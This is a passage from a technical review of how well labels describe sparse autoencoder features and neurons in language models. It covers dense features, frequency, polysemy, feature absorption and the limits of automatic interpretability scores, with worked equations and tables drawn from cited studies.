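Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues noticed such pairs in GPT-2 and took them for a training failure, in which one feature cancels unwanted activations of the other. Sun and colleagues think each pair represents a single quantity. An SAE activation can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two features. The retraining test fits this explanation better, but some pairs could still be training failures. If a pair represents one quantity, the top passages for the two features show only its extremes.

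Sun and colleagues sort dense features into six types:

| Type | What the features track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or passage |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which changes from text to text |
| Nullspace | Signals with little direct effect on which token comes next |
| Alphabet | Possible next tokens that begin with a particular letter |
| Meaningful-word | The part of speech of the current token |
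| PCA | The directions in which the model's activations vary most |

Top passages would probably reveal few of these. Position is unrelated to what a passage is about. An alphabet feature concerns the next token, while an explainer mostly looks at the text where the feature is active. One such feature in layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose probability it affects most begin with R. Some nullspace features regulate how confident the model is in its prediction, which a reader can't see in the text.

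Context-binding features are the hardest to give a single label. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer; in another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature of a pair while it continued a text, and a language model judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs where steering worked best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

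A researcher who read 20 passages from 20 different texts would probably conclude that such a feature has no meaning, even though its meaning within each text is fairly clear. Sun and colleagues concede that these features might instead have one abstract meaning that is hard to put into words.

### Neurons that track word frequency

Word frequency is usually a confound in this kind of research, but a unit can also represent it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found what they call token frequency neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M. They chose this model because its training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it.

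Before a language model outputs probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. A token frequency neuron raises or lowers each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ without the neuron and $q_i$ is the token's frequency, adding $c \log q_i$ to each logit changes the probability to

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\, q_i^{\,c}}{\sum_j p_j\, q_j^{\,c}}$$

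If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, $c = 0.1$ doubles its probability relative to the other token, and $c = -0.1$ halves it.

To find token frequency neurons, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding constant the part of the logits that follows log frequency. Much of the effect disappeared for these neurons.

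One of them, neuron 417 in layer 23, makes the model less confident by moving its predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. It does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, so Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

A correction that removed every effect of word frequency would also remove such a neuron's main function. Its top passages would also be little help in labeling it, because the frequencies that matter are those of all possible next tokens, and the tokens in the passages may have nothing in common.

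### Dominance and the ranking test

The largest test of whether prominent features have worse labels is Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They ranked features by dominance, the share of the total SAE activation on a token that comes from one feature. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $x$, its dominance there is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

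If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1 on a token, the strongest has a dominance $\rho_i(x)$ of 0.6. Mean dominance is the average of $\rho_i(x)$ over all tokens, including those where the feature is inactive. A feature that is active on 10% of tokens and contributes 5% of the total activation each time has a mean dominance of 0.005. Mean dominance therefore depends on both how often and how strongly a feature fires, so a feature that fires often but weakly can rank low.

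Activation is distributed very unevenly across features. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often, out of thousands, contribute 7.8% of the activation on a token. In some SAEs, they contribute more than 30%.

Zhang and Wang's test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), divides an SAE's features into four equal groups by mean dominance and samples 20 from each. An explainer reads the 20 strongest passages for a feature and writes a label of at most 15 words. The scorer then uses the label to rank three new passages, one each from a strong, a medium and a weak activation group, by how strongly they should activate the feature. Each feature gets 20 such questions, and its score is the share of rankings that are exactly right. Guessing would score about 17%, since three passages can be ordered in six ways.

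They evaluated more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, and the other three quarters scored 64.1%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 7 \times 10^{-8}$), but it amounts to only about half a question out of 20, and about 35% of SAEs didn't show it. The difference also varied with SAE design. Dominant features scored 5.9 points lower in BatchTopK SAEs but slightly higher in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, though not significantly.

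Dominant features also tend to fire more often, so frequency could have caused the gap. For example, if a feature is active in more passages, its strong and medium passages may be closer together and harder to put in order. Zhang and Wang paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one from the same SAE that had a similar firing rate. The gap was 2.1 points in the matched pairs (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.1) and 1.6 points in the same analysis without matching, so differences in firing rate don't explain it. A feature's strength when it is active may matter. The matching also didn't control for what a feature responds to, and dominant features may more often be of a kind that is hard to describe, such as those that track position.

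The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Zhang and Wang tested six SAEs with every combination of two language models as explainer and scorer. Dominant features scored lower on average each time, but the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points. For three larger Qwen3 models, only 42% to 50% of SAEs showed a gap in this direction, no more than we'd expect if dominance had no effect. For Gemma-2-9B, 75% did.

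The test also leaves out most rare features. A feature had to be active in at least 80 passages, and the sample typically had 1,600 passages of 16 tokens each. The tide feature, which is active on 0.02% of tokens, would have about five activations in a sample of that size. The 64.1% score therefore applies to fairly frequent features, and the test can't show how their labels compare with those of much rarer ones.

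### Yes-or-no tests at the two extremes

Zhang and Wang chose a ranking test because yes-or-no tests can be uninformative for both very rare and very frequent features. They imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose the label mentions only Socrates. If the scorer sees 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90% chance that the feature is inactive on all of them. In that case, the half-right label gets a perfect score if the scorer answers "inactive" every time.

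The reverse can happen with a feature that is active on nearly every token. A random sample then has few or no inactive tokens, so the scorer can't detect that the label is too broad. If a feature is active on 90% of tokens, the label "any text" has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem with an automatic method that describes features as short token patterns. The features of one SAE looked easy to explain on average because many of them were active so often, with a quarter of all features active on any given token.

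Detection tests usually avoid this by using similar numbers of active and inactive passages. The label "any text" then scores no better than chance. The Socrates label still does quite well. If half of the active passages are about Los Angeles, the scorer accepts only the other half and rejects all the inactive passages, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75. If the active passages all come from the top activations and those are all about Socrates, the label gets a perfect score again.

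Yes-or-no tests also ignore how strongly a feature is active. Zhang and Wang compared them with a ranking test on 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a wrong label that swapped what activates the feature strongly with what activates it moderately. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80, while the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. They also ran a yes-or-no test on two SAEs whose dominant features had scored about 12 and 10 points lower on the ranking test, and the gap disappeared. They chose these SAEs for their large gaps, so this result doesn't establish how often yes-or-no tests miss such a gap.

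### One direction that fills the importance rankings

Researchers can't label every feature by hand, so they often start with the most important ones. A common measure of a feature's importance is how much the model's prediction error rises when they remove it. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in some models this ranking mostly selects features that don't recur when they retrain the SAE.

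The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of a model's activations at a few token positions, often the first. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, these values caused 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations to lie along a single direction.

An SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 along the dominant direction and $u$ any vector of length 1 at right angles to it. To reconstruct an amount $a$ along $v$, the SAE can use one feature that points along $v$. It can also use two features that point partly along $v$, each with an activation of $a / (2\cos\theta)$:

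$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(v\cos\theta + u\sin\theta) + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(v\cos\theta - u\sin\theta) = a\,v$$

The parts along $u$ cancel. This works for any $u$ and any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees, so SAEs with different random starts can learn different features and reconstruct the direction equally well. If one of the two features is removed, the other's part along $u$ no longer cancels. At 60 degrees, this leaves an error of $0.87a$ along $u$, which is very large when $a$ is a massive activation. The error makes the model's predictions worse, so the removed feature looks important.

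Delisle and Tan compared the 50 most important features of an SAE with the features of another SAE trained on the same activations. They counted two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Four other models gave similar results, but in the Gemma 2 models about 90% of the most important features had a match. The Gemma 2 models also had the lowest share of variance along the dominant direction.

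Two experiments support the explanation. TopK SAEs have no penalty on the size of activations. Such a penalty is larger for a pair of slanted features than for a single aligned one. When Delisle and Tan added one to GPT-2's SAE, matches among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%. They also removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained SAEs on the rest, and added the direction back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised matches from 4–40% to 73–99.5%.

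Delisle and Tan didn't label any features, so these points about labels are inferences. A researcher who labeled the 50 most important features of GPT-2 would mostly describe features that another training run wouldn't produce. Some features would also be hard to label. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that reconstruct the dominant direction are active almost only at the first token, so their top passages would again show unrelated opening words.

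The features that are important by this measure need not be the ones that fire most often. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, the most frequent features matched best between runs. But Delisle and Tan found that, in models including Pythia-160M, the most important features hardly ever recur.

### Weighting scores by firing rate

An average label score usually counts every feature equally, so a feature that is active on half of all tokens has no more influence than one that is active on one token in a million. A firing-rate-adjusted score gives more weight to frequent features. If feature $i$ has firing rate $r_i$ and label score $s_i$, the weighted average is

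$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, s_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Suppose 99 features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have labels that score 0.9, while one feature is active on 50% of tokens and has a label that scores 0.5. The ordinary average score is 0.90, but the average weighted by how often each feature is active is 0.57.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that this adjustment can change which design looks better. One of their features was strongly active inside Python documentation but weakly active in all sorts of text. To get rid of weak activations that don't fit a feature's label, they trained dictionaries whose activations could only be 0 or 1. Most of these were skip-transcoders, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of part of a layer from its input.

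In SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, the labels of binary features scored at least as well on fuzzing as those of ordinary features. When the scores were weighted by firing rate, the labels of ordinary features scored slightly higher. The binary dictionaries had learned some extremely frequent features with poor labels. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information that weak activations once carried had moved into these frequent features.

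The reversal doesn't hold for every model. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features still scored higher on fuzzing after weighting, at 0.80 compared with 0.66. The weighted scores may also be noisy, because Quirke and colleagues labeled 100 features per layer, so one or two extremely frequent ones can determine a layer's average.

The ordinary average is a reasonable guide for someone searching a dictionary for a particular concept, because they care about individual features. An average weighted by how often each feature fires is more relevant to explaining what the model is doing on a typical token, since frequent features will keep coming up.

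### A radiology model with no correlation

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, found no correlation between how often a feature fires and how well its label scores. They studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays, and labeled almost all of the 16,384 features in one SAE, whereas most studies label only a sample.

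Their most frequent features still had poor or vague labels. One was active on 99.3% of token positions, and its label scored 0.40, where guessing would give about 0.5. Another was active on 86.8%, and its label, "Detailed comparison with prior images highlighting interval changes", scored 0.67. By contrast, a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle below the lungs) was active on only 0.03%, and its label scored 0.97. These examples are compatible with the correlation across 16,000 features, because a handful of extreme features barely affects it.

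The study is also weak evidence that frequency doesn't matter among the other features. Labels were generally poor, with 46% scoring below 0.5 and only 1.8% above 0.75, so there was little variation in quality for frequency to explain. The explainer was given only text, although the model also processes X-ray images. Bouzid and colleagues also took the active examples for their test from the top fifth of each feature's activations, so the test would probably miss cases where a frequent feature's label fits its strong activations but not its weaker ones, as with GPT-2's first-token feature.

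## What happens when a word or a feature has several meanings?

When a word or a feature has several meanings, a label taken from the top activations can be wrong in three ways.

The label may cover only one sense of a word when the feature responds to all of them. Suppose a feature is active on every use of "bank", including river banks, and the corpus contains a lot of financial news. The top 20 passages could all be about lenders, and the explainer would then write "financial institutions".

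When a feature has several unrelated triggers, its label may describe only the strongest, as with Zhang and Wang's hypothetical feature for Socrates and Los Angeles. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL is probably a real example. OpenAI had listed it as possibly having a single meaning, but *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) grouped a larger sample of its strong activations and got labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

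The label may also cover words on which the feature is inactive. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on words starting with S, but not on "short", where a narrower feature for that word is active instead. They call this effect "feature absorption".

The "bank" label should be broader, the GPT-2 neuron needs several labels, and the label for words starting with S needs a list of exceptions. Reading weaker activations could reveal the river sense of "bank" or the neuron's other triggers, but not the exception "short", because that word doesn't activate the feature at all.

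### Common words have more meanings

Common words tend to have more senses than rare ones, so an apparent effect of frequency may really come from polysemy, or the reverse. The linguist George Zipf, after whom Zipf's law is named, also proposed that a word's number of meanings $m$ falls roughly with the square root of its frequency rank $r$. Since frequency $f$ is roughly proportional to $1/r$,

$$m \propto r^{-1/2} \quad\text{and}\quad f \propto r^{-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \propto f^{1/2}$$

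Under Zipf's meaning-frequency law, a word 100 times as common as another would have about ten times as many meanings. Zipf deduced this relationship but never measured it, according to *Zipf's laws of meaning in Catalan* (2021). *The origins of Zipf's meaning-frequency law* (2018) reports that later researchers have confirmed it in various languages. They often count senses in WordNet, a lexical database, or its equivalents in other languages, as *Polysemy and brevity versus frequency in language* (2019) does for English, Dutch and Spanish.

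Suppose a researcher finds that labels are worse for features that respond to common words. Common words may fill the top 20 passages because they have more chances to produce an extreme activation. They may also have more senses for a label to leave out. The researcher can't tell from this finding alone which explanation is right.

### Separating frequency from polysemy

Regression can separate the two by estimating the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) applied it to BERT's vectors for words in context in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. Their data came from the Word-in-Context dataset, which has 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had marked whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "You must carry your camping gear" and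 "Sound carries well over water".

For each pair, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the word's two vectors. They then fitted an equation of this form, separately for pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings:

$$\text{similarity} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_2 f + \beta_2 \log_2 m + \beta_3\,\text{same form} + \beta_4\,\text{noun}$$

"Same form" is 1 if the word is spelled the same way in both sentences, and "noun" is 1 if it is a noun and 0 if it is a verb. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates how much the similarity changes when a word is twice as common but has the same number of senses:

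| Pairs | Frequency alone | With number of senses | With all four factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | −0.011 | −0.009 | −0.010 |
| Different meanings | −0.014 | −0.012 | −0.013 |

Controlling for polysemy barely changes the effect of frequency. A word 1,000 times as common as another has a similarity about 0.1 lower, even when its meaning is the same in both sentences. For pairs with the same meaning, the number of senses has no significant effect once the equation includes all four factors.

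Frequency and number of senses are harder to separate as explanations of how widely a word's vectors spread out. Zhou and colleagues again measured this spread by the radius of the smallest ball containing ten of a word's vectors. Among the words in the dataset, frequency alone explains 48% of the variance in the radius, the number of senses alone explains 45%, and the two together explain 58%. Frequency therefore adds 13 percentage points to what the number of senses explains, and the number of senses adds 10 points to what frequency explains. Either one could account for the remaining 35 points.

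WordNet's sense counts are also an imperfect measure of polysemy. If they miss some of the variety in a word's meanings, the regression will attribute part of that variety's effect to frequency. Zhou and colleagues studied vectors rather than feature labels, but a study of labels would face the same overlap between frequency and polysemy. A researcher who controlled for only one of these factors could easily attribute the other's effect to it.

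### Do features separate the senses of a word?

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) tests whether SAEs use different features for different senses of a word. It uses 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In one pair, astronauts walk in outer "space" and there is a "space" between someone's teeth. Every test word is a single token in GPT-2, so the token is identical in both sentences and only the context differs.

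For each sentence, Minegishi and colleagues found the feature with the highest activation on the test word. Ideally, this top feature would be the same whenever the meaning is the same and different whenever the meaning differs. They tried three publicly available SAEs:

| Model | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meanings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 |
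| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 |

Chance accuracy is 0.5. In all three SAEs, most pairs with different meanings have the same top feature. If a researcher labeled that feature from passages that all used one sense, the label would be wrong for the other sense. In Pythia and Gemma, pairs with different meanings are about as likely to share a top feature as pairs with the same meaning, so the top feature is almost useless for telling the senses apart. Even the GPT-2 result is modest. Zhou and colleagues also got an accuracy of 0.66 on the dataset's development pairs just by checking whether the similarity of BERT's vectors was above a cutoff.

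Information about a word's sense could still be in other active features. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may reflect something unrelated to meaning. They also found that the full set of feature activations differs more between senses than the model's own activations do. But they made this comparison only for pairs with different meanings. Feature activations are mostly zeros, and lists of mostly zeros tend to look different anyway, so the result doesn't show that the features track meaning.

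Minegishi and colleagues looked at which next tokens each top feature makes more likely, to see what the features represent. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, these tokens include "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "space" as the gap between teeth, they include "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The features for "ball" are less convincing. When the word means a formal dance, the top feature promotes "oons", "istics" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with social gatherings, but these tokens look more like the endings of "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark", so the feature probably follows the word's spelling.

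### Better reconstruction and word senses

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. TopK and JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero, were both designed to do better on this measure than the standard ReLU design. Minegishi and colleagues trained all three on layer 4 of GPT-2 Small and compared their F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall:

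$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, $FN$ is the number of same-meaning pairs with different top features, and $FP$ is the number of different-meaning pairs with the same top feature. The last column below isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other two because the test has equal numbers of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs.

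| SAE | F1 | Same top feature, same meaning | Different top features, different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 90% | 53% |
| JumpReLU (threshold 0.001) | 0.667 | over 99% | 1% |
| TopK, 384 active features | 0.655 | 62% | 73% |
| TopK, 192 active features | 0.617 | 75% | 31% |
| TopK, 96 active features | 0.649 | 88% | 17% |

The ReLU SAE has the highest F1 score in both layer 4 and layer 6. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity doesn't necessarily give features that separate meanings better. An SAE whose top feature for a word was the same in every context would score 0.667. Only the ReLU SAE scores higher than that, and the JumpReLU SAE behaves almost exactly like this hypothetical SAE.

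The ranking of the designs is less certain than the general conclusion. In layer 4, TopK with 384 active features separated different senses 73% of the time, compared with 53% for ReLU, but its F1 score was lower because it also used different features for many pairs with the same meaning. In layer 6, the same calculation gives 34% for TopK and 65% for ReLU, so neither design is consistently better at separating senses. The paper's figures also don't fully agree. The F1 and recall of the ReLU SAE in layer 4 imply an accuracy of 0.72, but another table lists 0.66 for what seems to be the same SAE.

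These SAEs are also unusually dense. The ReLU SAE averages 531 active features per token, while GPT-2 Small's activations have only 768 dimensions. The comparison might give different results for the much sparser SAEs that researchers usually label.

Enlarging the dictionary in layer 4 from about 6,000 features to about 49,000 raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67, but doubling it again made little difference. Deeper layers separated senses more often, starting around layer 6, even though reconstruction error was higher there. This makes sense because the model needs several layers to combine a word with its context.

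Within layer 4, SAEs trained on the output of attention separated different senses most often. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the sense of a word could plausibly emerge there. However, these SAEs also had a lower F1 score than those trained on other parts of the layer. An SAE with random activations would separate nearly every pair, whatever the meanings, so the attention SAEs could have separated senses partly because their top features change with any change of context.

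### Writing several labels for one unit

If a unit has several triggers, an obvious solution is to give it several labels. This is what Kopf and colleagues' method, PRISM, does. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of web text in 512-token excerpts, and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. Take 1,000 excerpts at evenly spaced points in the top 1% of these averages.
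2. Use another model to turn each excerpt into a vector that represents its content.
3. Sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors together.
4. Give a language model the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and have it write a label for the cluster.

Kopf and colleagues then measure how similar each unit's five labels are. Very different labels suggest that the unit has several meanings. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, almost every label mentioned units of time, which suggests a single meaning.

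To test a label, they had a language model write ten texts about it and compared the unit's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the probability that a text about the label activates the unit more than an unrelated text does, so chance is about 0.5. They tested about 60 units in each of four models and compared PRISM with earlier methods that write one label per unit:

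| Units | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average label | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best-of-five scores make PRISM look better than it is, because the highest of five scores will usually beat a single one even if all the labels are equally good. Kopf and colleagues measured this advantage by scoring GPT-2 XL neurons with labels written for other neurons. The best of five wrong labels scored 0.65, and the average wrong label scored 0.52. PRISM's best-of-five score for these neurons is much higher, at 0.85, so at least one of its five labels usually describes something the neuron responds to. But the average PRISM label is only about as good as a single label from the earlier method.

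For SAE features, PRISM does no better than a single label. Kopf and colleagues take the low scores as further evidence against the idea that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. But the test may be unfair to SAE features. A sparse feature can be active on only one or two tokens in a text, and averaging over hundreds of tokens makes such activations very small. The formula in the paper also counts ties as failures, so a label fails whenever its feature is inactive on both texts, which rarely happens with neurons. This could explain how an average score can fall to 0.43, below chance.

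PRISM uses far more than 20 passages, but it still samples only strong activations. Kopf and colleagues tested whether this matters by repeating the procedure for GPT-2 XL with other parts of the activation range. Labels from the top quarter did as well as those from the top 1%. The best labels from the three lower quarters scored between 0.69 and 0.74, not much above the 0.65 for wrong labels. The weaker activations may still be meaningful, because a correct description of what activates a neuron weakly should lead to texts that activate it weakly, and those texts score low on this test.

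The researchers also have to choose the number of clusters in advance. With five clusters, a unit with one meaning still gets five labels, and a unit with eight meanings has some of them merged. A rare trigger is likely to be grouped into a larger cluster and left out of its label. For example, a trigger that accounts for 3% of the sample supplies only 30 of 1,000 excerpts, and each cluster's label depends on only its 20 strongest excerpts.

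Clustering by the content of the passage can also make a feature with one trigger look as if it has several. Suppose a feature detects the word "the". Its passages could fall into clusters about sport, cooking, law and other topics, and PRISM might give it five different labels. Instructing the language model to focus on the marked tokens in the prompt reduces this risk, but the clusters still depend on the whole excerpt. Different labels therefore don't prove that a unit is polysemantic, but they are a reason to examine it more closely.

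PRISM is also slow. Labeling one unit takes about nine minutes on a high-end graphics processor, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 100 days.

### Neurons whose meaning depends on activation strength

A neuron's meanings may differ in how strongly they activate it. Haider and colleagues found that news stories on different topics often activate the same neuron at different typical levels. One neuron in Llama mostly responds to science and technology. Stories near the mean of its activations for that topic are about computer chips. Those near the upper edge have more to do with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi hotspots, and those near the lower edge include stories about gene-edited animals and soldiers voting by e-mail. A label based on the top activations would describe only the stories closest to business news.

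Haider and colleagues tested whether these ranges affect the model's behavior. They chose a topic and computed each neuron's mean activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on texts about it. They then set a neuron to zero only when its activation lay between $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ and $\mu + 2.5\sigma$, and compared this with always setting it to zero. If different topics use different ranges, the selective version should impair the model's ability to recognize other topics less.

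Removing only the range reduced the harm to other topics but did not eliminate it. In Llama, removing neurons completely lowered accuracy by 93 percentage points on the chosen news topic and by 66 on the other topics. Removing only the range lowered accuracy by the same amount on the chosen topic and by 48 points on the others. In GPT-2, it lowered accuracy on the other topics by 6 points, compared with 16 for complete removal.

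The remaining damage suggests that the ranges overlap considerably. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean covers about 99% of a normal distribution. If two topics have the same spread, their ranges are separate only when their means are more than five standard deviations apart. Haider and colleagues also report more overlap in early layers and in neurons that respond less strongly to a topic. Their "concepts" are the categories of labeled datasets, such as sports or business, so a neuron could separate these well and still mix several triggers within each one.

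### Are SAE features better separated than neurons?

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used the same idea to compare neurons with SAE features. For each unit, let $P_i$ be the distribution of its activations on texts or words of category $i$, and let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions. Their separability score is

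$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(P_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If a unit's activations look the same in every category, $M$ is equal to each $P_i$ and the score is 0. If the distributions never overlap, the activation always reveals the category and the score is 1. These are the average scores for one layer of Gemma-2-2B and two SAEs trained on it:

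| Categories | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of name | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

SAE features score higher on all five datasets, and the larger SAE scores higher than the smaller one. Part of this advantage may come from sparsity alone. Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one category, and a rare feature can get that score by chance. If a feature is active on two texts, and each is equally likely to be about any of four topics, there is a 25% chance that both are about the same topic. Larger SAEs usually contain more rare features, so this could also explain some of the difference between the two SAEs.

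A simpler comparison avoids this problem by considering only the units that respond most strongly. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech and checked how many appeared in all four lists. The share was about 38% for neurons and 18% for features of the smaller SAE. SAE features are less polysemantic than neurons by this measure, but many still respond strongly to several categories.

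The SAE's advantage over neurons also depends on taking activation strength into account. When Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove a category from the model by switching off whole units, SAEs gave more selective results than neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they instead reduced each activation according to how typical it was of the category, SAEs were more selective in 38 of 40. This suggests that a single label for all of a feature's activations often misses differences between them.

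### Features with missing cases

Feature absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, each of length 1. Its activation on "short" is then $u + v$. An SAE could reconstruct this with two features, one for each direction. Each has an activation of 1 and a decoder direction of length 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.

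The SAE could also use one feature for "short" whose decoder direction is $u + v$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. For this to work, the "starts with S" feature must be inactive on "short". An encoder direction of $u - v$ achieves this:

$$(u - v)\cdot u = 1, \qquad (u - v)\cdot(u + v) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The feature is therefore active on other words that start with S but not on "short". The same saving is possible whenever one concept always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

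Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE on artificial data with four known features whose directions were at right angles. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that one feature was active only when a more common one was. The SAE's version of the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, and the decoder direction for the rarer feature became a mixture of both.

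Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words and examined an SAE with about 16,000 features. Feature 6510 detects words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" it is inactive and feature 1085 is active. Feature 1085's decoder direction is only slightly similar to the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as similar as feature 6510's. But feature 1085's activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations.

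To check that the model uses this information, the researchers removed feature 1085 and measured how much the model still favored the correct letter. Removing this feature had a far larger effect than removing any other. After they took out just the part of feature 1085 that points towards "starts with S", removing the rest of the feature no longer had a significant effect.

Labels from top activations would be misleading for both features. The label "words that start with S" would be too broad for feature 6510, because it includes "short". The label "the word 'short'" would fit every passage that activates feature 1085, but a researcher looking for the parts of the model that handle spelling would probably ignore a feature with that label.

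Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one concept among several features. In another SAE for the same model, one feature is active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm to labels because each feature can be described accurately. Absorption, by contrast, leaves a gap that no simple description fits, since the missing words have little in common except that each has its own feature.

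Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Their count is probably too low. It includes a case only if the general feature is completely inactive and a single narrower feature has by far the largest effect, so it misses words that several features absorb together.

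The gaps are also likely to fall on fairly common words, because these tend to have their own features, as Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. A label such as "words that start with S" could then be right for most S words in a dictionary but wrong much more often for the S words in ordinary text.

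## Do automatic interpretability scores reveal wrong labels?

Automatic scores can reveal that a label is unrelated to its feature. They are much worse at revealing that a label is too broad or too narrow, because most tests use passages where such a label is rarely wrong.

### A good score for a rare feature

Suppose a label matches 90% of the passages that activate a feature and 5% of those that don't. Its accuracy on a balanced test is then 92.5%, the average of 90% and 95%.

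Now suppose the feature is active in one passage in 10,000, which is not unusually rare for an SAE feature. In a million passages, 100 activate the feature, and the label flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, or 49,995. Only 90 of the 50,085 flagged passages, about 0.18%, activate the feature.

In general, if a feature is active in a share $p$ of passages, and its label catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $q$ of the rest, then

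$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + q(1-p)} \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + (1 - q)}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on $p$ at all, so it can't reflect how rare the feature is. It also barely changes when a label becomes much more precise. These are the results for the same feature if the label still catches 90% of active passages:

| Inactive passages wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
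|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.5% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 94.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 94.95% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 94.995% | 47% |

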